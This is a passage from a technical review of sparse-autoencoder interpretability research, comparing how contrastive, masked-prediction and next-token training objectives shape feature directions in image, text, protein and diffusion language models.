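Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, question whether image and text features for the same concept share a direction. They trained one SAE on a model's image embeddings and another on its text embeddings, then looked for an atom from each that fire on the same matching image-text pairs. They measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between atoms whose activations had a correlation of at least 0.6.

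| Atoms compared | Average cosine distance |
|---|---|
| Image atoms from two training runs | 0.17 |
| Text atoms from two training runs | 0.17 |
| Image atom and text atom | 0.56 |
| Image atom and text atom, both among the 5% most stable | 0.27 |

An image atom and a text atom for baseball, for example, were 0.42 apart. Correlated atoms may not represent exactly the same concept, so Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with 65 object categories that people had labelled. For each category, they picked the image atom and the text atom that best detected it, and the average distance between the two was 0.51. Unstable atoms probably account for part of this distance, since it is much smaller for the most stable atoms, though still greater than the typical distance between two runs on the same modality.

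If a concept's image and text directions differ, splitting them can lower an SAE's reconstruction error. Lee and colleagues prove that when features are very sparse and there are enough atoms, a separate atom for each direction gives the lowest error. With too few atoms, the SAE merges directions that are close together, whether or not they represent the same concept.

They also calculate that, for a single concept whose two directions have cosine r, an alignment reward makes the SAE merge the directions into one atom only if the reward's weight exceeds 2(1 − r)/(1 + r). Merging loses a fraction (1 − r)/2 of the concept's squared strength. At r = 0.44, the average in their measurements, the weight must exceed 0.78 and the loss is 28%. At r = 0.999, a weight of 0.001 is enough and the loss is 0.05%.

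### Whether the two results conflict

The measurements are consistent with each other. Suppose "baseball" has the direction (1, 1.13, 0) in images and (1, 0, 1.13) in text, before scaling to length 1. The cosine between them is 0.44, yet both contain the same first component. An SAE can use one atom for each modality, or a shared atom for the first component and a separate atom for each remainder. The proof by Kaushik and colleagues uses the same rewriting. The split version needs one active atom per embedding and the shared version needs two, so a strict sparsity limit favours the split. The shared version reduces the total number of atoms in the dictionary only if many concepts have the same remainders.

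The aligned SAE's results are also consistent with this explanation. Dhimoïla and colleagues gave the reward a weight of about 0.0001. Their loss has a different scale, so the threshold does not apply exactly, but such a weak reward should merge only directions that almost coincide. In their synthetic test, it did not merge directions that were far apart.

The two papers' theories disagree about what a modality gap implies. Lee and colleagues assume that a matching image and caption have identical codes, so a gap can arise only if at least one concept has a different direction in each modality. Dhimoïla and colleagues allow some information to exist in only one modality, which can produce a gap even if every shared concept has a single direction. Identical codes are the less realistic assumption, because captions leave out much of what a photograph shows, but the measured distances don't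 depend on it.

Researchers also disagree about whether to align atoms during training. When Lee and colleagues added the Iso-Energy reward to a TopK SAE, retrieval using the codes found the right COCO caption for an image 4.7% of the time, compared with 6.1% without the reward. That difference is within the variation between runs, and the test is not a direct replication because the original method used matching pursuit. Lee and colleagues' own method trains separate SAEs and then pairs their atoms by how often they fire together. It found the right caption 16.0% of the time, with slightly lower reconstruction error, but it paired the best image atom with the best text atom for only 29 of the 65 labelled categories, compared with 16 for an ordinary shared SAE.

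The split therefore has two sources. The models represent some of each concept differently in images and text, and ordinary SAEs can also split a concept where its image and text directions coincide. The contrastive objective does not make either inevitable, since most features of the sparser version of Sparse CLIP respond to both modalities. But Lee and colleagues point out that a concept raises the average similarity of matching pairs in proportion to how often and how strongly it occurs, so training may align the directions of rare concepts less well. They did not test this.

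## How does masked prediction arrange features?

Masked prediction uses the hidden parts of each input as targets, so it doesn't need labels or matching pairs. A hidden part can be a token from a fixed list or a patch of pixels. These two cases use different losses, which encourage the representation to keep different information.

### Hidden tokens and hidden pixels

BERT and the protein model ESM-2 replace some tokens with a placeholder and predict the originals. If M is the set of hidden positions and x̃ is the text with its placeholders, the loss is

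−Σ_{i∈M} log p(xᵢ | x̃)

The masked-prediction loss is the cross-entropy of next-token prediction, except that the model sees context on both sides and the loss covers only the hidden positions. Researchers usually train SAEs on complete inputs, so this loss shapes most of the vectors they use only indirectly, through those vectors' effect on predictions at other positions.

A masked autoencoder (MAE) typically hides 75% of an image's patches. An encoder f processes the visible patches x₁, and a decoder g predicts the pixels of the hidden patches x₂. The loss is

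E‖g(f(x₁)) − x₂‖²

Researchers discard a masked autoencoder's decoder after training, much as they discard SimCLR's projection head, so a sparse autoencoder trained on the encoder uses activations from several layers before the loss.

Squared error is lowest when the model predicts the average of everything that could fill the gap. If a hidden patch is equally likely to be black or white, the best prediction is grey, which is also the best prediction for a patch that is certainly grey. The loss on that patch therefore doesn't train the encoder to distinguish the two situations. A model that chose between the tokens "black", "white" and "grey" would have to distinguish them, because the probabilities differ. Token prediction therefore trains a model to represent anything that changes the probability of an option, even if the average stays the same.

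### Which correlations a linear MAE learns

Bisulco, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *From Linearity to Non-Linearity*, solve the problem exactly for a linear encoder A and a linear decoder B. Each row of X is an image, each patch is hidden with probability m, and the model has to rebuild the whole image. Averaged over all masks, the loss is

‖X − (1 − m)XAB‖² + m(1 − m)‖GAB‖²

The first term is close to an ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction error. The second comes from the randomness of the masks and discourages the model from relying on pixels in the same patch. Let S = XᵀX, and let D be S with all correlations between different patches set to zero, so that GᵀG = D. The best decoder then keeps the leading eigenvectors of

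S[(1 − m)S + mD]⁻¹S

With no masking, this is just S, and the model keeps the directions with the most variance.

Masking can change which direction an encoder keeps, as in an image of three pixels where each pixel is its own patch. Pixels 1 and 2 have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, while pixel 3 has variance 2 and is independent of both. An ordinary autoencoder with room for one direction keeps pixel 3, because its variance of 2 exceeds the variance of 1.8 along the direction that pixels 1 and 2 share. With a masking ratio of m, pixel 3 still has a score of 2, but the shared direction has a score of 3.24/(1.8 − 0.8m). The encoder therefore switches to the shared direction when m exceeds 22.5%, and at m = 75% that direction's score is 2.7. If pixels 1 and 2 were in the same patch, D would include their correlation, and the encoder would keep pixel 3 at every masking ratio.

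The masking ratio controls how strongly the model favours correlations between patches, and the patch size controls how far apart two pixels must be for their correlation to count as one between patches. In linear masked autoencoders trained on CIFAR-10, raising either one made reconstructions draw on more distant pixels. In vision transformers, larger patches did the same, but the masking ratio had much less effect. The transformers also used different pixels for different images, which no linear model can do.

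The theory does not determine the angles between features, because multiplying the decoder by any invertible matrix, and the encoder by its inverse, leaves the loss unchanged, much as in the softmax models. The masking ratio and patch size determine which subspace the encoder keeps, but the features within it can be perpendicular or overlap heavily. The analysis also assumes that the model has no more latent dimensions than the image has pixels, but Bisulco and colleagues note that vision transformers often have more when images are small.

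### Why fresh masks help

In October 2026, Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, analysed a model with a single hidden unit whose loss covers only the hidden coordinates. If Σ is the covariance of the data and ρ the proportion hidden, the reward for storing a unit direction r is

- without masking: rᵀΣr
- with masking: ρ(1 − ρ) rᵀ(Σ − diag Σ)r

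where diag Σ contains each coordinate's own variance. In the three-pixel example, the reward for pixel 3 falls from 2 to 0. The reward for the shared direction falls only from 1.8 to 0.8, leaving aside the common factor ρ(1 − ρ). A hidden pixel cannot help to predict itself, so independent variation earns nothing, however large it is. Pixel 3 kept its score in Bisulco and colleagues' version because their loss also rewards rebuilding visible pixels.

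Medina Moreira and colleagues consider data with one shared signal and independent noise that is stronger in some coordinates than in others. They prove that, for some noise distributions, masked training at least partly recovers the signal's direction once the number of samples is a large enough multiple of the number of dimensions. For these distributions, an unmasked linear autoencoder, which amounts to principal component analysis, fails however large that fixed multiple is.

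The number of masks per sample matters too. For weak signals, the number of samples needed is proportional to

1 + (1/K)(1/(2ρ(1 − ρ)) − 1)

where K is the number of masks that training reuses for each sample. The formula comes from the replica method, a technique of statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but simulations of the model support the predicted benefit of more masks. It gives these requirements, relative to drawing a fresh mask every time:

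| Proportion hidden | One mask per sample | Ten masks per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 75% | 2.7 | 1.2 |

A small BERT experiment followed the same pattern. The average score on eight language tasks rose from 62.7 with one mask per text to 65.8 with ten and 66.4 with fresh masks. In vision transformers on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, fresh masks clearly helped only when training did not also randomly crop and flip the images. Cropping changes what a fixed mask hides, so it partly substitutes for fresh masks.

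Both theories predict that an MAE learns features shared by several patches more readily than features confined to one, even when the confined ones carry more variance. An SAE trained on an MAE should then find fewer atoms for single-patch features than an SAE trained on an ordinary autoencoder. But the second theory has only one signal to recover, so it cannot address superposition, and its tests on real networks measured accuracy rather than features.

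### Masking as implicit alignment

Zhang, Wang and Wang (2022), in *How Mask Matters*, argue that an MAE does something close to contrastive learning without being given any pairs. Two visible views count as partners if the same hidden patches could complete both. The argument has three steps:

1. Scale outputs and targets to length 1. A low squared error then means a high dot product between the model's output h(x₁) and the hidden patches x₂.
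2. Assume that the decoder, with a suitable encoder, could rebuild x₂ from x₂ itself with an error of at most ε. Replace x₂ by that reconstruction, so that the dot product compares two network outputs.
3. Partners must both produce outputs close to the same reconstruction, so their outputs must be close to each other.

The result is a lower bound on the loss,

L ≥ −½ E[h(x₁)·h(x₁⁺)] − ε + constant

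where x₁⁺ is a partner of x₁. A low reconstruction error therefore requires similar outputs for partners. To extend this to the encoder, Zhang and colleagues also assume that the decoder neither stretches nor shrinks distances too much.

Partners are much rarer than the argument implies. Two different photographs almost never have identical pixels in 75% of their patches. Two masks of the same photograph are not partners either, because they hide different patches. For real images, the bound is informative only if the network treats similar hidden parts alike, which the theorem does not establish. Bisulco and colleagues also cite Littwin and colleagues, who dispute the contrastive interpretation on the grounds that MAEs and contrastive models learn different features.

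Measurements give some independent support for alignment. Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, masked the same image in 100 random ways and found that a pretrained MAE mapped all the versions to vectors with nearly the same direction. For one image, the vectors' lengths ranged only from 92.4 to 95.4. They report that directions differed between images, which suggests that the similarity doesn't come only from a strong component common to all images. In a sample of ten ImageNet classes, separate clusters for each class emerged around the ninth or tenth of 12 layers, although the model was trained without labels.

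If training aligns related inputs but doesn't push unrelated ones apart, the representations could collapse. Complete collapse is impossible in an MAE, because an encoder that gave every image the same vector would have an error at least as large as the variance of the hidden patches. But the vectors can still collapse into a few dimensions. Zhang and colleagues found that the effective rank of an MAE's representations on ImageNet-100 fell steadily during training. This fits their prediction but doesn't confirm the cause, since squared error also favours the few directions in which images vary most.

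Their remedy, U-MAE, adds a small penalty on the squared dot product between unrelated views, like the one in the spectral contrastive loss. It raised the effective rank substantially and changed accuracy as follows, for a ViT-Base encoder:

| Test set | Linear classifier, MAE → U-MAE (%) | After fine-tuning, MAE → U-MAE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.7 → 70.2 | 90.7 → 90.8 |
| ImageNet-100 | 61.2 → 67.5 | 86.9 → 86.8 |
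| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 55.4 → 58.5 | 82.9 → 83.0 |

The penalty made classes easier to read linearly but gave no advantage when the whole network was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning can create features as well as expose existing ones, so the large gap between linear and fine-tuned accuracy doesn't prove that the pretrained encoder stored the classes nonlinearly. The gap does make an MAE a harder case for the linear representation hypothesis than its fine-tuned accuracy would suggest. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced linear accuracy on ImageNet-100 to 45.1%, so the weight must be chosen carefully.

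### Masked against causal training on text

The BERT and EuroBERT models in published measurements of anisotropy differ from GPT-2 and Pythia in more than their loss. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) provide a much better controlled comparison of training objectives. They trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters, using masked prediction, next-token prediction (which they call causal) or both in sequence. All the models had the same architecture and saw the training texts in the same order.

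Models trained with masking generally did better at classifying texts, answering questions and retrieving documents. Causally trained models did as well or better at labelling individual words, learned faster at first and were less sensitive to the learning rate in later fine-tuning. For the same total amount of training, using causal training for the first quarter and masked training for the rest gave better results than masked training alone.

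All of these results are task scores after fine-tuning, so the study does not show whether the objectives arrange features differently. It also changes the attention pattern along with the objective, since causal training hides all later tokens from each position while masked training lets every position attend to the whole text. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues have released the models, so an SAE comparison is possible and would be informative.

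In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) come closer to measuring geometry. They adapted ModernBERT, a recent masked encoder, and its French counterpart to biomedical text. One version used masked prediction throughout, while the other switched to next-token prediction, then returned to masked prediction for a tenth as long. The detour raised average scores by 2.8 percentage points for the smaller French model, 1.2 for the larger one, and 0.3 to 0.8 in English.

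Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how far two models agree about which inputs are similar. By this measure, the detour from masked training changed representations in the first eight layers more than nine times as much as a different random seed did. The difference persisted when the return to masked training lasted as long as the detour. Freezing the first eight layers during the detour eliminated the benefit, while freezing the middle layers did not.

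Two encoders that finish training on the same objective can therefore still have different representations because of an earlier objective. CKA shows that the geometry changed but not how, because changes in anisotropy, in the overlap between features or in which features exist could all lower it. Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute the change to the denser training signal from next-token prediction, which scores every position. If they are right, the number of positions scored matters more here than the direction of prediction.

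### Sparse autoencoders on protein models

Protein models provide the most developed evidence on sparse dictionaries for models trained by masked prediction. ESM-2 treats a protein as a text whose tokens are amino acids, and biologists have annotated many proteins with the locations of binding sites, structural motifs and other features. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on all six layers of the smallest ESM-2 model, expanding 320 dimensions to about 10,400 atoms.

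They compared atoms with 433 annotated concepts using the F1 score, which combines precision (the fraction of the atom's activations that fall on the concept) and recall (the fraction of the concept's cases where the atom fires). They counted an atom as a match if its F1 score exceeded 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins.

| | SAE atoms | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Units per layer | about 10,400 | 320 |
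| Matches in the best layer | 2,548 | 46 |
| As a share of units | 24% | 14% |
| Distinct concepts matched | 143 | 15 |

Much of the SAE's 55-fold advantage in raw counts comes from having 33 times as many units. The scoring may also favour atoms, because it counts recall by region, which suits units that fire rarely. An atom that fires on two amino acids in every region of a given type gets full recall, although it misses hundreds of others. A control with shuffled model weights is more convincing, because its SAE had no atoms that matched biological concepts, though hundreds matched individual types of amino acid. The biological features therefore come from training, while an SAE can find the identity of the input token even in an untrained model.

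The difference between atoms and neurons shows that the concepts do not line up with neurons. Simon and Zou take it as a sign of superposition, but 143 concepts would fit along perpendicular directions in a 320-dimensional space. The 2,548 matching atoms outnumber the dimensions, but many match the same concepts, and an SAE can split one feature into several atoms.

The variety of features is still surprising for a model that mostly chooses between 20 amino acids. By the argument for linear identifiability, those choices fix at most 19 directions in the vector that enters the final softmax, and a classifier with 20 labels might discard nearly everything else. ESM-2 probably keeps more for two reasons. A hidden amino acid is often hard to predict, so small changes in its probabilities matter, and the vectors at visible positions have to supply the context for hidden ones.

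Other studies of ESM-2 also found that SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons. *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (Gujral, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) found this for every SAE and transcoder they trained. A transcoder is a variant that predicts a layer's output from its input. Many atoms for whole proteins matched terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary of gene functions. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found both generic features and features specific to one protein family. However, *ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that single atoms often still mix several concepts, and proposes using biological knowledge to guide training.

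A dictionary released in January 2026 for ESMC, a protein model with 6 billion parameters, has 16,384 atoms in 2,560 dimensions, with 64 active per amino acid. The classical guarantee of a unique code would cover at most 28 active atoms, even if the atoms overlapped as little as the Welch bound allows. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a linear classifier to assign enzymes to 161 classes from only the list of each protein's 64 strongest atoms. It was right 78.9% of the time, compared with 80.5% for a standard search for similar sequences. Adding the atoms' strengths raised its accuracy to 85.6%. The codes clearly preserve information about function, but without a comparison with ESMC's original vectors, these results don't show that the dictionary improves on them.

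### Features that match but do not control

Most of this evidence consists of matches between atoms and annotations, but Simon and Zou also steered ESM-2 and found that changing an atom at some positions altered predictions at others. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (Haque, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) shows why steering tests matter. The team worked mainly with p-IgGen, a next-token model with 17 million parameters that generates antibodies one amino acid at a time. They looked for features of the J gene, which encodes the last part of an antibody's variable heavy chain.

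A linear classifier on TopK codes identified the gene with an average F1 score of 0.93, and the best atoms fired on the part of the sequence that the gene encodes. But strengthening such atoms did not reliably make p-IgGen produce more antibodies with the chosen gene, IGHJ4. Haque and colleagues suggest that some of these atoms simply mark positions that vary little between antibodies.

They then tried an ordered SAE, which has to reconstruct the representation from its first atom alone, then from its first two, and so on, so that early atoms represent the most general properties. Strengthening one early atom steadily raised the share of IGHJ4 antibodies (the correlation with the strength applied was 0.94), and strengthening another lowered it (−0.98). These atoms fired more widely along the sequence and were harder to interpret. Adjusting early atoms in two other antibody models also worked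 for a different J gene.

Next-token prediction cannot explain the failure of the TopK atoms, because the ordered SAE succeeded on the same model. The ordered SAE also had a quarter as many atoms and trained on 100,000 sequences instead of 1.8 million, so the ordering may not explain its success. For ESM-2, as for models trained with other objectives, a high F1 score does not establish that the model uses a feature.

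The protein results do not show how well dictionaries recover features in other masked models. BERT-type text encoders choose among tens of thousands of tokens rather than 20 amino acids. Masked diffusion language models, which write text by filling in placeholders over several rounds, must make predictions with anywhere from a few tokens to almost all of them hidden. There is less reason to expect linear features in MAEs, because their decoders are nonlinear. Results from Fel and colleagues' dictionary for DINOv2 cannot be attributed to masked prediction alone, because it is only part of that model's loss.

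## What do side-by-side comparisons across objectives show?

Most dictionary studies examine one kind of model, so when two studies disagree, the cause may be the SAE, the test or the data rather than the training objective. A few studies apply one method to several models, which removes some of these differences, but the models usually still differ in much more than their objective.

### DINOv2, a ViT and SigLIP

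Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (September 2026, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*) trained ReLU, TopK and matching-pursuit SAEs on the patch representations of three image models: the self-distilled DINOv2, the contrastive image-text model SigLIP, and a ViT that is probably a classifier. The paper names no checkpoint for the ViT, but it cites only the work that introduced the architecture, whose main models were trained on labels. The images came from a bird dataset, 100 ImageNet classes and a dataset of everyday objects.

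All 27 combinations of SAE, model and image collection reconstructed the representations well, with R² between 0.89 and 0.99. Chiaburu and colleagues then used two scores to measure how interpretable the atoms were.

The monosemanticity score measures how much an atom fires for similar images. Let aᵢ be the atom's highest strength on any patch of image i, rescaled from 0 to 1, and let sᵢⱼ be the cosine between a separate "judge" model's embeddings of images i and j. The score is the average of aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ over all pairs of different images.

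The autointerpretability score measures whether a short description of an atom predicts where it fires:

1. A captioning model describes each cell of a 4 × 4 grid laid over the image.
2. A language model gets the captions for five images that activate the atom strongly, along with the atom's strength in each cell, and writes one sentence on what the atom responds to.
3. From that sentence and the captions for ten other images, five strongly activating and five random, the language model predicts the strength in each cell.
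4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

The table gives averages over the three image collections.

| SAE | Active atoms per patch | Monosemanticity: DINOv2 | ViT | SigLIP | Autointerpretability: DINOv2 | ViT | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 6,100 | 0.023 | 0.090 | 0.008 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| TopK | about 2,400 | 0.010 | 0.051 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
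| Matching pursuit | 100 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

For the ReLU and TopK SAEs, the ViT has the highest monosemanticity and the lowest autointerpretability on all three collections. The details of the study don't support the conclusion that label training produces atoms that are monosemantic but hard to describe.

The monosemanticity ranking may depend more on the model used to measure image similarity than on the model under study. Similarity is measured with SigLIP for the ViT's atoms, with DINOv2 for SigLIP's, and with the ViT for DINOv2's. If SigLIP gives most pairs of images a high cosine, the ViT's atoms score well whatever they represent. The formula also counts a pair as zero unless the atom fires on both images. An atom that fires at full strength on 1% of images can score at most 0.0001, even if those images are identical, while an atom that fires fully on every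 image gets the average cosine. The score therefore favors atoms that fire on many images. This would explain why the sparsest SAE has the lowest scores, and why the ReLU atoms for DINOv2 score eight times higher on the birds, which look fairly similar, than on the 100 ImageNet classes.

The ReLU and TopK codes are also hardly sparse. For each patch, the ReLU SAEs use about half of their 12,288 atoms, and the TopK SAEs use a fifth. Both counts are far higher than the 768 dimensions of the ViT and SigLIP or the 384 of this version of DINOv2, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the atoms are right.

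The ReLU dictionaries may not have learned much. On all three collections, their coherence is 0.2111 for both the ViT and SigLIP and 0.3146 for DINOv2. Random directions would give roughly 0.2 and 0.3. The encoder centres each atom's scores before the cut-off, so random directions would also leave about half the atoms active. The simplest explanation is that training barely moved the atoms from their random starting positions.

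Matching pursuit is therefore the only sparse method of the three. With matching pursuit, SigLIP has the lowest autointerpretability on every collection, and the ViT is close to DINOv2. The choice of SAE matters at least as much as the choice of model. DINOv2 averages 0.10 with TopK and 0.39 with matching pursuit.

The autointerpretability score has only slightly better support than the monosemanticity score. In a survey, 16 people did the same explaining and predicting task for two atoms. Across 14 images, their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Shuffling the captions reduced the language model's score to about zero, so the score does depend on the image content. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure can establish that an SAE's atoms are interpretable.

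### Accuracy on unfamiliar images

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs in a way that doesn't depend on describing atoms. They trained SAEs on the final image vectors of DINOv2, CLIP and a ResNet classifier, using ImageNet photographs. They then trained a linear classifier on the SAE codes and tested it on four image collections that contain the same kinds of object but differ from ImageNet in style or difficulty. The table shows accuracy in percent, first with the original vectors and then with the SAE codes.

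| Model | New photographs | Sketches | Hard photographs | Artistic renditions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 75.0 → 75.5 | 62.2 → 63.4 | 58.2 → 61.8 | 75.2 → 66.3 | 67.6 → 66.7 |
| CLIP | 70.2 → 72.5 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 57.5 → 55.8 | 55.8 → 55.4 |
| ResNet | 68.6 → 66.4 | 28.8 → 25.4 | 5.0 → 2.6 | 27.3 → 23.2 | 32.4 → 29.4 |

DINOv2 did best on all four, but it already led before anyone fitted a dictionary. With SAE features, the average generalisation score falls for all three models, and DINOv2 loses almost nine points on artistic renditions. Olson and colleagues report that SAE features improve generalisation, but this is true of only some collections.

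The ResNet lost the most, three points on average. Olson and colleagues also found its representations so specific to ImageNet that reconstructing them was trivial. Both findings would fit a partly collapsed classifier. But the ResNet is also a convolutional network trained only on ImageNet. *Retrieval Geometry Shapes Cache-Based Clip Adaptation* (2026) reports that DINOv2 was trained on 142 million curated images and CLIP on 400 million captioned ones. We can't tell from the comparison which of these differences matters.

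### Where in the image a feature fires

In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (May 2026) compared image models through a dictionary trained only on text. A linear map feeds an image model's patch vectors into a language model, which then answers questions about the image. Training adjusts only this map, using the usual loss on the answers plus a penalty for patch vectors that the language model's existing SAE reconstructs badly. The SAE's atoms already have labels from text, so an atom labelled "cat" should fire on the patches that show a cat.

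To test this, Kravets and colleagues took the most active atoms for COCO images and kept those whose labels named an object in the picture. They then checked whether the patch with the strongest activation lay inside the human-drawn box around that object. With Gemma-2-2B as the language model, the patch was inside the box 93% of the time for DINOv2, 70% for I-JEPA and 20% for CLIP. I-JEPA is a masked model that predicts the representations of hidden patches instead of their pixels.

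The training objectives plausibly explain this gap. CLIP's loss compares a whole image with a whole caption, so nothing in it requires a patch vector to describe its own patch, whereas DINOv2 and I-JEPA have training targets for individual patches. But CLIP's score rose with larger language models, most clearly with Gemma-2-9B, so part of its deficit comes from the translation into text features. The study also does not train SAEs on the image models themselves, and one trained directly on CLIP's patch vectors might find features that the linear map loses.

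Giving a model a target for each patch isn't enough to make it represent whole objects, either. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) used probes to predict whether two patches belong to the same object. Accuracy was 86.7% for the small DINOv2, 84.2% for a supervised ViT, 82.9% for CLIP and 76.3% for an MAE, against a baseline of about 72.6%. CLIP did much better here than in the localisation test, and the MAE, which has the most explicitly local target, did worst.

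Training with labels may produce more single neurons that distinguish groups of classes. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) counted the coordinates that could each separate a group of ImageNet classes from other images reasonably well. For primates, a supervised ViT had 107 and DINOv2 had 30. For dogs, the counts were 8 and 0. The supervised model had an advantage because the groups consist of classes it had learned to name.

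### Anisotropy in nineteen text encoders

Parupudi's June 2026 comparison of text encoders uses no dictionaries, but it covers more models than any of the image studies. Parupudi called an encoder crowded if a single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance. By this measure, only one of the ten contrastive embedding models was crowded, compared with eight of the nine other language models. GPT-2 was the most extreme case, with 41% of its variance in one coordinate, a participation ratio of about 2 out of 768, and an average cosine of 0.996 between two random sentences.

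The crowded group includes both next-token models, such as GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, and masked ones, such as BERT and RoBERTa. So the divide is between contrastive training and language modelling of either kind. The exception is E5-Mistral, which is contrastive but crowded. SFR-Embedding-Mistral is also contrastive and has the same base model, Mistral-7B, but is well spread.

The directions with the most variance also seem to affect the two groups differently. When Parupudi removed the top ten from the crowded encoders, the average correlation between cosine similarity and the correct answers on seven language datasets rose from 0.32 to 0.42. In the well-spread encoders, the same step lowered it by 0.014. Subtracting a dominant direction before training an SAE, as Delisle and Tan did for language models, might therefore discard useful information from a contrastive model.

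Differences within one type of model can be as large as those between types. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) measured five commercial text-embedding models and found anisotropy scores from 0.15 for one of OpenAI's to 0.70 for Mistral's. These differences came from a shift of the mean, which an SAE's offset can absorb. They did not predict how useful the embeddings were. Among code models, *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) found an average cosine of at least 0.94 in every layer of StarEncoder, a masked model. For two next-token models, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, the lowest layer averages were 0.74 and 0.84.

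### Identical features can look dissimilar

Instead of comparing dictionaries, many studies compare representations directly, with measures such as CKA. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show how this can mislead. Suppose two models represent the same sparse features z, but one computes A_a z and the other A_b z, where the columns of each matrix are that model's feature directions. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, then with many inputs

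CKA ≈ Tr(G_aG_b) / √(Tr(G_a²) Tr(G_b²)), where G = AᵀA

Each entry of G is the dot product of two feature directions, so the score depends on which features overlap in each model as well as on which features the models contain.

In the toy model, CKA can be higher for two models that share fewer features. For example, two models can each store features 1 to 4 in two dimensions, as opposite pairs. If the first pairs 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while the second pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, their CKA is 0.5, even though they store the same features. Two other models might each store four features in four orthogonal directions, one storing features 1 to 4 and the other features 2 to 5. These models share only three of their four features, but their CKA is 0.75.

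The effect grows with superposition. For n features with independent random directions in m dimensions, the expected CKA is about m/(m + n). With 32,000 features in 768 dimensions, that is 0.02, even if both models store exactly the same features. A low CKA between a classifier and a contrastive model could therefore mean either that the objectives produce different features or that the models arrange the same features differently.

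Comparing sparse codes instead should avoid the problem, provided that the SAEs find the true features. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, SAE codes restored most of the lost similarity when the features were sparse enough to recover. They then tested the method on DINO and CLIP. For most pairs of models and layers, one model's codes predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. This is weak evidence that the two models share hidden features, because some of the advantage comes from the setup. The researchers trained the SAEs jointly, with a loss that included how well each model's code reconstructed the other model's activations, and each code had twice as many entries as the activations.

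In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) trained each SAE separately, which is a fairer test. They fitted dictionaries of 16,384 atoms to 30 sets of representations from text, image, image-text and language models, and measured how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours two models had in common. The SAE codes usually agreed more than the original vectors, especially between images and text. The original vectors of MAEs agreed unusually little with those of other models, but most of this gap disappeared in the codes. MAEs may therefore represent much the same properties as other image models, in a different arrangement.

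Part of the improvement may come simply from removing components that nearly all inputs share. Bangachev and colleagues dropped atoms that fired on more than 10% of inputs, which would remove such components. Subtracting the mean from the original vectors, without an SAE, also raised agreement between every pair of models.

### Comparisons with fewer differences

No published study appears to train one architecture on one dataset with all four objectives and then fit dictionaries to the results. Two studies of diffusion language models come closest.

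Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, fitted TopK SAEs to MDLM and SEDD, two small models with the same architecture and training data. MDLM's loss is a form of masked prediction, while SEDD learns ratios between the probabilities of different texts. The two models' features had an average cosine similarity of 0.08. MDLM's features were more similar to those of Dream (0.23) and LLaDA (0.15), which are about 60 times larger but share MDLM's type of loss. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the objective matters more than the architecture.

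That conclusion needs a baseline comparison between networks that differ only in their random seed, because such networks can arrange the same features along different directions. The four models include no such pair. Differences can also come from the SAEs themselves. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model share only some of their features, and a smaller fraction as the dictionary grows.

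Zhou and colleagues also made a measurement that doesn't depend on directions. They calculated how strongly each atom's activity differed between positive and negative reviews, then used these differences to calculate how many atoms effectively carried the distinction. SEDD spread sentiment over 2.6 times as many atoms as MDLM and formality over 2.2 times as many, but concentrated topic in fewer. Changing the loss may therefore affect how finely an SAE splits some properties and not others, though the evidence comes from one layer of one model for each loss.

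*DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared masked diffusion with next-token prediction by using the same SAE recipe on Dream and on Qwen2.5-7B, the next-token model Dream was built from. Replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised Qwen's loss, as it normally does. In Dream's early layers, a reconstruction from few atoms lowered the loss. A comparison of LLaDA with LLaMA-3-8B showed the same pattern.

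A perfect reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged, so a lower loss doesn't show better recovery. The SAE must have removed something that harmed Dream's predictions, but it's unclear what. The study's measure of reconstruction can't settle this, because it divides the error by the activations' squared length rather than their variance. If the mean accounts for 90% of the squared length, an SAE that always outputs the mean scores 0.9.

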